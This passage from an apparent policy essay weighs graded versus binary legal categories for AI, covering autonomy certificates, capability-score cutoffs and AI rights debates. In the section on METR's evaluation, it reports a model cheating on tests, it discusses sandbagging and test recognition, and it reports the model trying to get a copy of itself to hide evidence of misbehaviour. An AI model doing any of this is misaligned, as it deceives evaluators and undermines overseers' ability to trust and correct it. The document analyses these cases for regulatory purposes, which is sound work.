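Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, keep categories but make them easier to move. They follow a system on three dimensions: decision authority (who really decides), process autonomy (how far the system runs without supervision) and accountability (how responsibility is divided). Regulators would watch for the system approaching thresholds such as these:

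- Verification to delegation: people can no longer check every output and start to rely on samples.
- Process to outcome: people can no longer follow how the system works, so they have to judge its results.
- Information to authority: the system stops merely advising and starts deciding.
- Individual to collective: the behaviour that matters comes from many systems interacting.

A hospital might install diagnostic software to advise doctors, who are free to reject its suggestions. If they gradually stop rejecting any, the software is in effect making the diagnoses, even though it is still officially described as advisory. Engin and Hand suggest tracking how often doctors overrule the software, which would reveal a change that can't be seen from a fixed category based on the official description.

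Overrule rates are easy to misread, though. Suppose doctors overruled the software in 12% of cases last year and 2% this year. They may have stopped checking its suggestions, or the software may be making fewer mistakes. The hospital could find out by slipping wrong suggestions into a supervised exercise and counting how many the doctors caught.

Engin and Hand compare their thresholds to those for body mass index, where 25 and 30 mark "overweight" and "obese", and to those for credit scores, where lenders raise the passing mark in a recession. People already know how to calculate body mass index and credit scores, but Engin and Hand accept that measuring a system's position on their dimensions is an unsolved problem. Accountability may not even be a quantity. For example, splitting responsibility between a hospital and a software company is different from leaving it all with the hospital,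 but it isn't obviously more or less accountability.

The comparison with lenders also leaves out a difference in incentives. A bank that sets its passing mark too low loses its own money, but when a regulator relaxes a threshold under pressure from industry, other people bear most of the consequences. Engin and Hand warn against changing categories too often, because companies need to know which rules apply to them. Moving a threshold only at fixed dates and with published reasons would help limit industry pressure and keep the rules predictable.

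### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues, whose five levels depend on the user's role, propose tying permissions more directly to grades. An independent body would issue an "autonomy certificate" that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate in a particular environment. The developer would have to argue, with evidence, that the agent is safe at that level, and would need a new assessment after changing the agent's model or tools.

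A certificate might allow a shop agent to reorder candles at level 5 and dismiss staff at level 4, where a person must approve each action. Other companies could check the certificate before letting the agent place orders with them. A British vehicle authorisation would work similarly, since it identifies the feature and where the feature may operate, and is listed in a public register.

Certificates suit autonomy better than capability, because a developer can build in a limit on autonomy and an inspector can check for it. Certificates still depend on managers reading what they approve. Certifying agents one at a time would also reveal little about what hundreds of them might do together.

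### One model, three scores

Capability scores are harder to turn into permissions because the score can depend on decisions that have little to do with the model. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that aimed to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In some tasks it hid code in its draft submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

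METR had to decide how to score these attempts. Suppose a model tries 20 long tasks, solves six honestly, fails six honestly and cheats on eight. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same choice greatly changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column applies an invented rule under which special duties begin at 40 hours.

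| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Under a 40-hour cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Exempt |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Covered |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts | Covered |

The model is the same in all three rows. A developer that wanted to avoid the duties would argue for the first row, and a worried regulator might argue for the third.

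The best way to score cheating depends on what the cutoff is for. A business that wants working software gains nothing from a program that only fools the tests, so it should count cheating as failure. For someone worried about hacking, a clever exploit might be evidence of the ability that matters. It would be better to measure that ability separately than to count the exploit as a success, since stealing the answer to a 100-hour task doesn't show that the model could do 100 hours of work. A regulator who uses a single horizon should set the scoring rule before anyone sees the results.

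A fixed rule would settle the argument but would not make the number reliable. Discarding the runs that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which partly explains the width of the second interval. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. That approach is reasonable, but it would be hard to write into a statute as a cutoff.

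The evaluation also shows the limits of outside grading. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR said the review changed none of its conclusions. But it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Errors, evasion and change

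Even without cheating, a cutoff turns small errors into large differences in treatment. If the interval of 5 to 40 hours comes entirely from random error, readings are typically off by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. A system with a true horizon of 30 hours would then score above a 40-hour cutoff about 29% of the time. One with a true horizon of 60 hours would score below it about 22% of the time, and its developer would avoid the duties by chance.

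If a developer could run five independent tests of the 60-hour system and choose which result to submit, it would have a more than 70% chance of getting at least one result below 40. If the regulator insisted on averaging all five results on a logarithmic scale, the chance of escaping the duty would fall to about 4%. Averaging can't correct an error that affects every test alike, such as a bad rule about cheating.

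The regulator also has to decide how to treat a system whose interval includes the cutoff. Applying the duties whenever the top of the interval reaches the cutoff protects the public but burdens some systems that don't need them. Waiting until the bottom of the interval passes the cutoff spares those systems but gives the public less protection. With cheating counted as failure, the top of GPT-5.6 Sol's interval was exactly 40 hours, so under the first approach, a 40-hour cutoff would cover the model only if the rule included systems "at" the cutoff and not just those "above" it.

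Companies also change their behaviour to stay below a threshold. Many French labour laws apply once a firm has 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that unusually many French firms stay just below that size. An AI developer could similarly stop training at 16 trillion tokens. This achieves what the regulator wanted if the company makes its product less dangerous, but does harm if the company lowers the proxy and leaves the danger unchanged.

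Deliberate underperformance in tests, which AI researchers call sandbagging, is a more serious form of evasion. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A developer could train a model to fail dangerous tasks when tested, or a model might learn to do so without anyone intending it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

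METR found it somewhat reassuring that this misconduct was easy to see, because OpenAI would probably notice anything worse. It credited OpenAI for monitoring internal use of the model and for not training the model to make its reasoning look more acceptable, which might have taught it to conceal its intentions. But METR would worry more about a future model that seemed much better behaved, since it might only have learned to avoid detection. A good result is therefore weaker evidence once a system can recognise a test. METR thinks ruling out such evasion requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which the usual pre-release tests don't provide.

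A system can also change after passing a test honestly, its users may start trusting it with bigger decisions, and the rules it must follow can change. The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart noted that Britain's Highway Code changed 14 times from 2016 to 2019, so a self-driving car's behaviour could become illegal without any change to its software.

The British Act deals with this better than a single test would. The authorised company remains responsible for the vehicle, and officials can suspend an authorisation while they investigate a suspected problem. Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* adds that the Secretary of State must assess the whole self-driving fleet every year. Suspension has a fallback, because a car with a steering wheel becomes an ordinary car and the driver is responsible again. The official notes suggest switching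 the feature off remotely so that nobody uses it by mistake. A hospital or shop that has dismissed the staff who once did its AI agent's work may have no such fallback, which is a reason to require one before deployment.

### Duties that rise in steps or continuously

Regulators can reduce the incentive to stay just below a cutoff by making the duty grow with the score. The table shows how much capital a developer would have to set aside under three invented rules, using the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

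| Estimated horizon | $20 million from 40 hours | $500,000 per hour | $5 million per doubling above one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | $0 | $5.7 million | $17.5 million |
| 71 hours | $20 million | $35.5 million | $30.7 million |
| 270 hours | $20 million | $135 million | $40.4 million |

Under the stepped rule, going from 39 hours to 40 costs the developer $20 million. Under the hourly rule it costs $500,000, so there is little reason to stop at 39 or to argue about a small error. But a large error matters a lot under the hourly rule, where the three ways of scoring cheating lead to bills that differ by a factor of about 24. If the duty instead rose with each doubling, the bills would differ by a factor of about 2.3. So a continuous duty works best when the measurement is fairly good, or when the formula makes the duty rise slowly.

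The score also needs meaningful units. A regulator that charges $5 million per level of autonomy is assuming that every level adds the same risk, but ordinal levels show only rank. Insurers avoid this problem by using expected losses, which are already in dollars. If one delivery robot causes $300 of damage a year on average and another causes $900, the insurer can charge the second operator about three times as much before adding its own costs. This requires a record of claims, so it works much better for common small accidents than for rare catastrophes that have no record.

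A continuous duty can end up too low when it depends on self-assessment, as banks' capital rules show. A bank must hold more capital if its assets are riskier, and regulators let large banks estimate some of those risks with their own models. Because the models could produce implausibly low requirements, international regulators agreed in 2017 that the result shouldn't fall below 72.5% of what a standard formula would give. An AI regulator could similarly limit how much a developer's own tests reduce its capital requirement.

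Many duties, such as reporting an incident or fitting a working off-switch, are all-or-nothing, so they can't rise continuously. They need cutoffs, but a regulator can set these at different levels so that no single one is worth much effort to avoid. For example, registration could begin at 10 hours, outside testing at 40 and compulsory insurance at 100.

Driving could combine both approaches. There will be a yes-or-no rule on whether the person in the seat must watch the road, but the price of insuring the car can vary with its safety record. Insurers will need to know whether the software or the person was in control when the car crashed, and Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies access to that data as one of the main questions the government still has to settle.

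## The general case for graded categories and the case for a sharp line

People who want the law to grade non-human actors, as insurers grade cars, usually rely on what we can call the continuity argument:

1. The properties that justify treating actors differently, such as agency and capability, come in degrees.
2. An actor's treatment should follow those properties.
3. A binary category treats nearly identical actors very differently if they fall on opposite sides of its line, and treats very different actors alike if they fall on the same side.
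4. Therefore, categories for actors should be graded.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is clearly true of capability and autonomy. It is less certain for agency, because enactivists set a minimum, and for sentience, which may be all-or-nothing. The argument is therefore stronger for rules about what an actor can do than for rules about whether anyone can wrong it.

The second premise explains why some people distrust a line between humans and everything else. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Who Has Rights?*, asks how anyone could say that animals matter but AI does not, even if it can suffer, "without simply stamping one's feet". Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, reply in effect that machines aren't the kind of thing that can have or lack rights. If they are correct, a sharp line between humans and machines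 is based on a relevant property that machines lack. That would settle whether machines have rights, but regulators would still have to decide how closely to watch them.

Even when a property varies continuously, the right treatment may change abruptly. Suppose two AI agents each pay $100 a day for their servers and have $30 saved. One earns $99 a day and runs out of money in a month. The other earns $101 a day and can keep running indefinitely, even after its owner dies. The agents are almost identical, but only the second needs a permanent arrangement for who is responsible for it.

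The third premise depends on where the line is. Every living animal is clearly human or clearly not, because the species in between died out, so a line around humanity doesn't separate beings with nearly identical ancestry. It could separate beings with similar abilities, and AI developers may fill the gap in ability between humans and non-humans as they release slightly better models every few months.

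The third premise also counts against most graded schemes. A five-level scale has four lines, each separating nearly identical systems. Suppose a duty can cost a developer up to $20 million, systems are spread evenly along a 100-point scale, and tests are wrong by two points on average.

| Scheme | Systems that get the wrong duty | Size of each mistake | Average mistake across all systems |
|---|---|---|---|
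| One line | 2% | $20 million | $400,000 |
| Five levels | 8% | $5 million | $400,000 |
| Continuous duty | Nearly all | $400,000 on average | $400,000 |

Grading spreads the mistakes out without reducing the total. This is still an improvement if large mistakes do disproportionate harm, as when a $20 million bill bankrupts a small company.

### Heaps and birthdays

Ancient writers credited the Greek philosopher Eubulides with the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. But removing 9,999 grains one at a time leaves a single grain, which isn't a heap.

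The same reasoning would imply that newborns are mature enough to vote. A single day never seems to make the difference between being mature enough and not, and if we start with a 40-year-old and go back one day at a time, we reach a newborn after about 14,600 steps. Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning fails, but it must fail somewhere, so we can't accept that nearly identical cases must always get *identical* treatment. We could still hold that they should get *similar* treatment, which is the principle the continuity argument needs.

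The age of majority shows why a society might sometimes give up even that principle. Japan lowered its age from 20 to 18 in 2022, while Scotland lets people make most contracts at 16. No discovery about teenagers could show that one of these ages is exactly right. Any age between about 16 and 21 is defensible, so the choice is partly arbitrary. But there is good reason to have a line somewhere, because the alternatives are to give toddlers the powers of adults, to give nobody those powers, or to test everyone's maturity individually.

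A critic who asks "why 18 and not 17?" therefore still has to show that some alternative to a sharp line would work better, after counting the alternative's drawbacks.

Unlike a species line, though, an age line excludes people only temporarily. A mature 16-year-old has to wait two years to vote, but so did everyone else, and nearly everyone eventually reaches voting age. An octopus or an AI system will never become human. Convenience is a much weaker defence of a line that permanently excludes beings with interests of their own.

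### What grading adds

Grading also has practical advantages that don't depend on the continuity argument. One is that rules can be proportionate. Suppose a full safety review costs $50,000, while an automated check costs $200 and prevents half of any harm. The review is too expensive for a simple agent that causes $5,000 of harm a year, but the check would save a net $2,300 a year. A rule that required either a full review or nothing would lose these savings, which come to $23 million a year for 10,000 such agents.

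Grading also gives early warning. If a model's time horizon is 10 hours and doubles every four months, it will reach 40 hours in eight months. A regulator who records only whether the horizon is above 40 hours would get no advance notice. The forecast is rough, since an error of a factor of 1.7 in the first measurement would move the date by about three months. But even five months' notice is useful to a regulator who has to hire inspectors.

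A third advantage of a scale is that it has room above the human range. A human-or-machine test puts a pocket calculator in the same category as a system that could outperform 10,000 engineers, and no improvement in the system would change its category. With a scale, a legislature could add a level for systems that can do the work of a large organisation.

Anyone designing a graded scheme would still have to decide what a higher level should mean. As children become more capable, adults usually give them more freedom. Rules for AI mostly work the other way, so that a more capable model faces more tests and tighter security. Both responses make sense, because capability makes an actor better both at using freedom well and at doing damage. A single score can't show which consideration should outweigh the other, so a graded scheme needs evidence about how a system behaves as well as what it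 can do.

### Rules, standards and the number of cases

Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as "Don't drive faster than 70 miles an hour", from standards, such as "Don't drive unreasonably fast". The legislature decides in advance what a rule permits, whereas a court decides afterwards whether a particular driver broke a standard.

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow argued that rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply, so they are better when similar cases come up often. Suppose a rule for classifying AI agents costs $2 million to write and $100 per agent to apply, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $2,000 per agent in expert time. The rule is cheaper if there are more than 1,000 agents to classify.

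By this reasoning, a court that hears one elephant's case every few years has time to examine the animal's abilities in detail, but an office that registers hundreds of companies a day doesn't have time for such scrutiny. AI agents are numerous, which favours rules, but the technology changes so quickly that a rule might become obsolete before it has covered 1,000 similar agents.

Kaplow treated simplicity as separate from his argument, although the argument is often taken to favour simple lines. Speeding fines that rise with each extra 10 miles an hour are graded, but they are still a rule because anyone can look up the fine beforehand. His argument therefore counts against judging each AI system afresh, but not against a published table that assigns different duties to different scores.

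Rules leave less for a company's lawyers to argue about, although companies may try to stay just below a cutoff. Rules also let people comply without hiring a lawyer, as drivers do with a speed limit. Scoring each system on many dimensions loses some of this benefit, because the operator of a shop agent may not know the agent's score until an expert calculates it.

### The power to grade

A graded scheme gives power to whoever assigns the grades. Until the Voting Rights Act of 1965, officials in parts of the American South could make people pass a literacy test before they registered to vote. Registrars often gave Black applicants harder passages and failed them for trivial mistakes. The stated purpose was to measure ability, which does come in degrees, but the tests let officials choose who could vote. Officials have far less discretion over an age requirement, which they can check against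 a birth certificate.

Delaware's proposed trial of AI-run companies would also rely on officials' judgement. Christopher Bruner, a professor of business law, told WHYY that he hoped the officials would be reluctant to admit hazardous companies, but that the proposal did not make clear whether they would be.

Companies might also benefit from uncertain categories. Earle (2026), in *AI Consciousness Could Become A Regulatory Moat*, suggests that AI companies could gain if officials came to see their products as possible beings with interests, because new competitors would find it harder to afford licences, audits and limits on testing. This is speculation about motives, and the rules would also restrict the companies that asked for them. But large companies can usually bear fixed costs more easily than small ones, whatever their motives.

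A sharp line also gives power to the people who draw it, such as the legislatures that classed slaves as property. But a legislature draws a line publicly and seldom moves it, whereas an assessor who assigns scores can make thousands of small decisions that few people notice. Publishing the scores and letting people appeal would reduce this difference.

Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, want a sharp line because companies already switch between classifications. After a 14-year-old boy killed himself following months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot, his mother sued. The company argued that the chatbot's words were speech that users had a constitutional right to receive, and that product liability law didn't apply because the company offered a service. In May 2025, a federal judge accepted neither argument. Stanger and Schneier describe a similar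 pattern at xAI, which claimed in court that its Grok model's outputs were protected speech. When Grok praised Hitler the year before, xAI blamed a code update independent of the model, and an apology appeared under Grok's name.

A clear rule that people are responsible for their machines would make this harder. But a graded scheme could include the same rule, since a company's responsibility for a chatbot needn't fall as the chatbot's score rises.

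Grading AI by ability could also change how people think about each other. Fasel argues in *Robot Rights without Human Frights* that the main danger to human status is basing a robot's entitlements on its individual characteristics. If a high reasoning score earned an AI system certain rights, someone might ask why a human with a lower score has them. This is the equality problem again, and a line drawn around all humans keeps it from arising in law.

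### The "rights monster"

Granting an actor a few rights may also make it harder to refuse the rest. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, make the most detailed recent case for this. The title of their working paper, *The Rights Monster* (2026), recalls Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that gets so much pleasure from resources that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Together with Hoel's summary, *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), the paper supports this reconstruction:

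1. An entity deserves the rights of a natural person only if it has a unified consciousness that endures over time and includes strongly good and bad experiences.
2. Present AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, given their architecture. Any consciousness they did have would be of the wrong kind, especially in systems that work as swarms.
3. So present AI systems don't deserve those rights.
4. Legislators may still give AI systems some legal powers, most likely by letting them run companies.
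5. Companies have acquired many of a person's rights, which an AI system could use by running one.
6. Some AI systems will use those rights to obtain more. They can argue for themselves, and people see them as human much more readily than they do companies.
7. Rights are a form of freedom from control, so humans will gradually lose control of systems that never deserved this freedom.

The first three steps of the argument matter even to someone who only worries about a slippery slope, because they are meant to show that where it leads would be bad. English law let married women keep their own earnings from 1870, and women got the vote on equal terms with men in 1928. Giving women some rights probably did help them win others, but hardly anyone regrets this.

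The first step is open to question. A man with severe amnesia may have no memories that last more than a minute, yet he has all the rights of a person. Hoel and Aguirre could answer that he is still one subject throughout, whereas a swarm of copies may not contain any single subject. That is a reasonable defence of the requirement for personhood, but a being that existed for only ten minutes could still suffer during that time, so failing the requirement doesn't show that a system is owed no protection.

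The second step is an estimate, and Hoel is less confident than the paper might suggest. In *Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI*, he accepts that the case for AI consciousness has become stronger over the past year. He proposes building AI whose structure makes consciousness as unlikely as possible under every theory, for example by making it more like a lookup table, which lists an answer for each question. Developers then wouldn't need to work out exactly where consciousness begins, because their systems would be far from any plausible boundary.

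Removing the structures that some theories associate with consciousness may be very hard. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Anima, Bicameral* that doing so could also remove a model's ability to reason in several steps. Models also tend to rebuild deleted concepts elsewhere, and a complete lookup table would be too large to build.

### Companies without people

The fifth step depends on how much control the company's owner keeps. Hoel writes that an AI running a company "inherits all those rights too", including the right to spend money on elections. Yampolskiy made a similar claim in 2018. But a human chief executive uses her company's rights on its behalf without acquiring them, and the owners can dismiss her if they dislike how she does so. Delaware's draft keeps an owner of this kind, who chooses the AI manager.

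Argentina's President Javier Milei sent Congress a draft bill for a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots could own as well as run, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). Human shareholders would be optional. If no human owner can dismiss the manager, there is little practical difference between the manager using the company's rights and having those rights itself.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that such companies would leave no human to hold accountable. He warned of an "AI-state", in which non-human corporations govern the inhabitants, and compared it to Batavia, now Jakarta, which the Dutch East India Company ruled for its own profit.

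Milei replied that legal personhood would make AI systems easier to govern, because officials could monitor, fine, disable or dissolve them. This is a fair point about legal powers, but Milei had also promised to keep AI entirely unregulated. A government that uses light regulation and low taxes to attract AI companies has reasons not to use the powers he listed.

### Does partial status tend to grow?

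The sixth step needs evidence more than any other, because whether legislatures and courts stop after granting one right is an empirical question. The bundle view shows that a legislature can stop there, so the slippery slope is not logically inevitable.

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh described several ways one decision can make another more likely. A new right may give its holders more political power, for example, or change what the public regards as normal. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* adds that judges reason by analogy, so existing decisions about companies or intelligent animals could support a later claim for AI.

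The history of American companies gives Hoel and Aguirre some support, because it suggests that an actor with money for lawyers can use some rights to gain others. In 1819, the Supreme Court protected a college's charter from a state that had taken control of the college. By 2010, companies could spend unlimited amounts on political advertising, as long as they didn't coordinate it with candidates. They won many of these rights in court. Adam Winkler's *We the Corporations* (2018) counts 312 Supreme Court cases about companies' rights under the Fourteenth Amendment between 1868 and 1912, compared with 28 about the rights of African Americans, whom the amendment was written to protect.

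But after 200 years, companies still don't have all of a person's rights. They can't withhold documents to avoid incriminating themselves, and they can't vote in national elections. A few towns in Delaware do let companies that own property vote locally. In a 2018 referendum in Newark, Delaware, one property manager voted 31 times on behalf of different companies, and the city then changed its rules. The episode shows that governments can take a right back, and that it is dangerous to give votes to entities that someone can create in large numbers, which is also Hoel's objection to votes for AI.

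Another reason companies' history is an imperfect guide is that companies, as Chesterman notes, are groups of humans whose decisions ultimately trace back to people. American judges have often justified a company's rights as a way to protect the people in it. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a company with no people, but it might apply to a Delaware company with a human owner.

Animal law suggests the opposite. Britain's Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle and horses in 1822, and many countries later adopted much broader protections. Yet most legal systems still class animals as property, and two centuries of expanding partial protection haven't brought them close to full personhood.

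An obvious explanation for the difference is that companies can hire lawyers and fund campaigns, and animals can't. Two histories can't prove this, since companies and animals differ in many other ways. But if it is correct, the danger comes mainly from the powers to own property, make contracts and spend money on politics. A rule against cruelty to an AI system would give it none of these powers, so Hoel and Aguirre's warning about "almost any rights" looks too broad.

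They could reply that, unlike animals, AI can argue its own case in public without owning anything. Some campaigners already want it to have more than limited powers. Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs Be People Too* distinguishes "thin" personhood, such as a company's ability to own property and sue, from "thick" personhood, which includes political rights, and reports that groups such as UFAIR, which campaigns for AI rights, want more than the thin kind. Aguirre leads the institute, so this isn't independent support for his paper, but the demand for thick personhood does exist.

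Protections can also limit control directly. Eric Schwitzgebel's *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) points out that even a safety test might violate an AI system's rights if it puts the system through hypothetical situations. A protection against such tests could be dangerous even if it never led to further protections.

### Rights with an off-switch

The most developed replies to the central worry in *The Rights Monster* slightly predate its publication on 2 December 2026. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that rights would not prevent people from stopping a dangerous system, because under American law even an AI system with the status of a natural person could be subject to a compulsory off-switch.

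One argument distinguishes deleting an AI system from suspending it. Permanent deletion would be hard to reconcile with a right to continued existence. Suspending the system while storing its trained network and current state would be much easier to justify, because someone could restart it later. Courts already balance one person's rights against other people's safety, as in cases about quarantining someone with a dangerous infection. An AI system could similarly have a right to a review of its suspension without a right to keep running in the meantime.

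This is a good answer to the claim that any right means a loss of control, but it is less helpful against a gradual shift in political power. A system with money could campaign for weaker review rules while obeying every suspension order, and an off-switch would not stop a copy already running in another country.

Salib and Goldstein go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, arguing that withholding rights could itself be dangerous. They compare humans and AI systems with conflicting goals to rival nations, whose competition may become violent. In their view, property rights give an AI system something to lose and therefore a reason to keep the peace, whereas Hoel and Aguirre see that property as a resource the system could use to take control.

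### Grading with a few fixed lines

Many of these arguments are compatible with a mixed position, in which officials measure systems by degree but a few rules apply whatever the score. The fixed rules might be:

- A human, or an organisation run by humans, must answer for every AI system.
- A human must be able to suspend it.
- No AI system may vote, hold public office or spend money on elections.

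Requirements for testing, insurance and security, and any protections for the system itself, could then increase with the relevant scores. Hoel and Aguirre want every AI system to be registered and controlled by natural persons, and its decisions to be readable in court so that it can't shield anyone from liability. Their recommendations leave room for much of this grading, since a regulator could still require more of a powerful system than of a program that restocks paper.

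The mixed position answers several objections to grading. Owners stay responsible for a system even if an official scores it too high, and a company can't escape that responsibility by disputing the score. The fixed rules also withhold the powers that seem most likely to make partial status expand. Regulators still have the early warning and proportionate duties that a human-or-machine test can't provide.

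Legal rules don't remove the slippery slope entirely, since a later legislature can repeal them. A country could put them in its constitution, which would make them harder to repeal but also harder to correct. They also can't bind other countries, so a company that dislikes a requirement for a human owner could move to a country that accepts non-human corporations.

The rule about responsibility is easier to defend than the claim that only humans matter. It is meant to ensure that somebody can pay compensation or go to prison, so it can apply to an AI system whether or not the system has moral status. But if a system turned out to be a person, keeping it permanently under someone else's control would be a serious wrong. Schwitzgebel's dilemma is that denying AI systems rights may mean treating persons as disposable property, while granting rights may mean sacrificing human interests for something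 that feels nothing. Grading doesn't avoid this dilemma, because half the rights would be too few for a person and might be too many for a machine. Reviewing the fixed rules every few years would at least let officials respond to better evidence.

Human control is also a matter of degree, even if the law treats it as a fixed requirement. Suppose a manager is responsible for 700 agents, each making 50 decisions a day. Spending ten seconds on each decision would take her 97 hours a day. She could instead approve only the most important decisions, or rely on a summary and an off-switch. A legislature would have to say which of these counts as control.

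Human control gets harder as systems improve. A person can check whether an agent ordered the right candles, but she may be unable to tell whether a system that outperforms 10,000 engineers has designed a safe aircraft. She could still switch the system off, provided it didn't prevent her, but she might not know when to. The requirement for human control would then work worst for the most capable systems, even though it applies equally to all of them.
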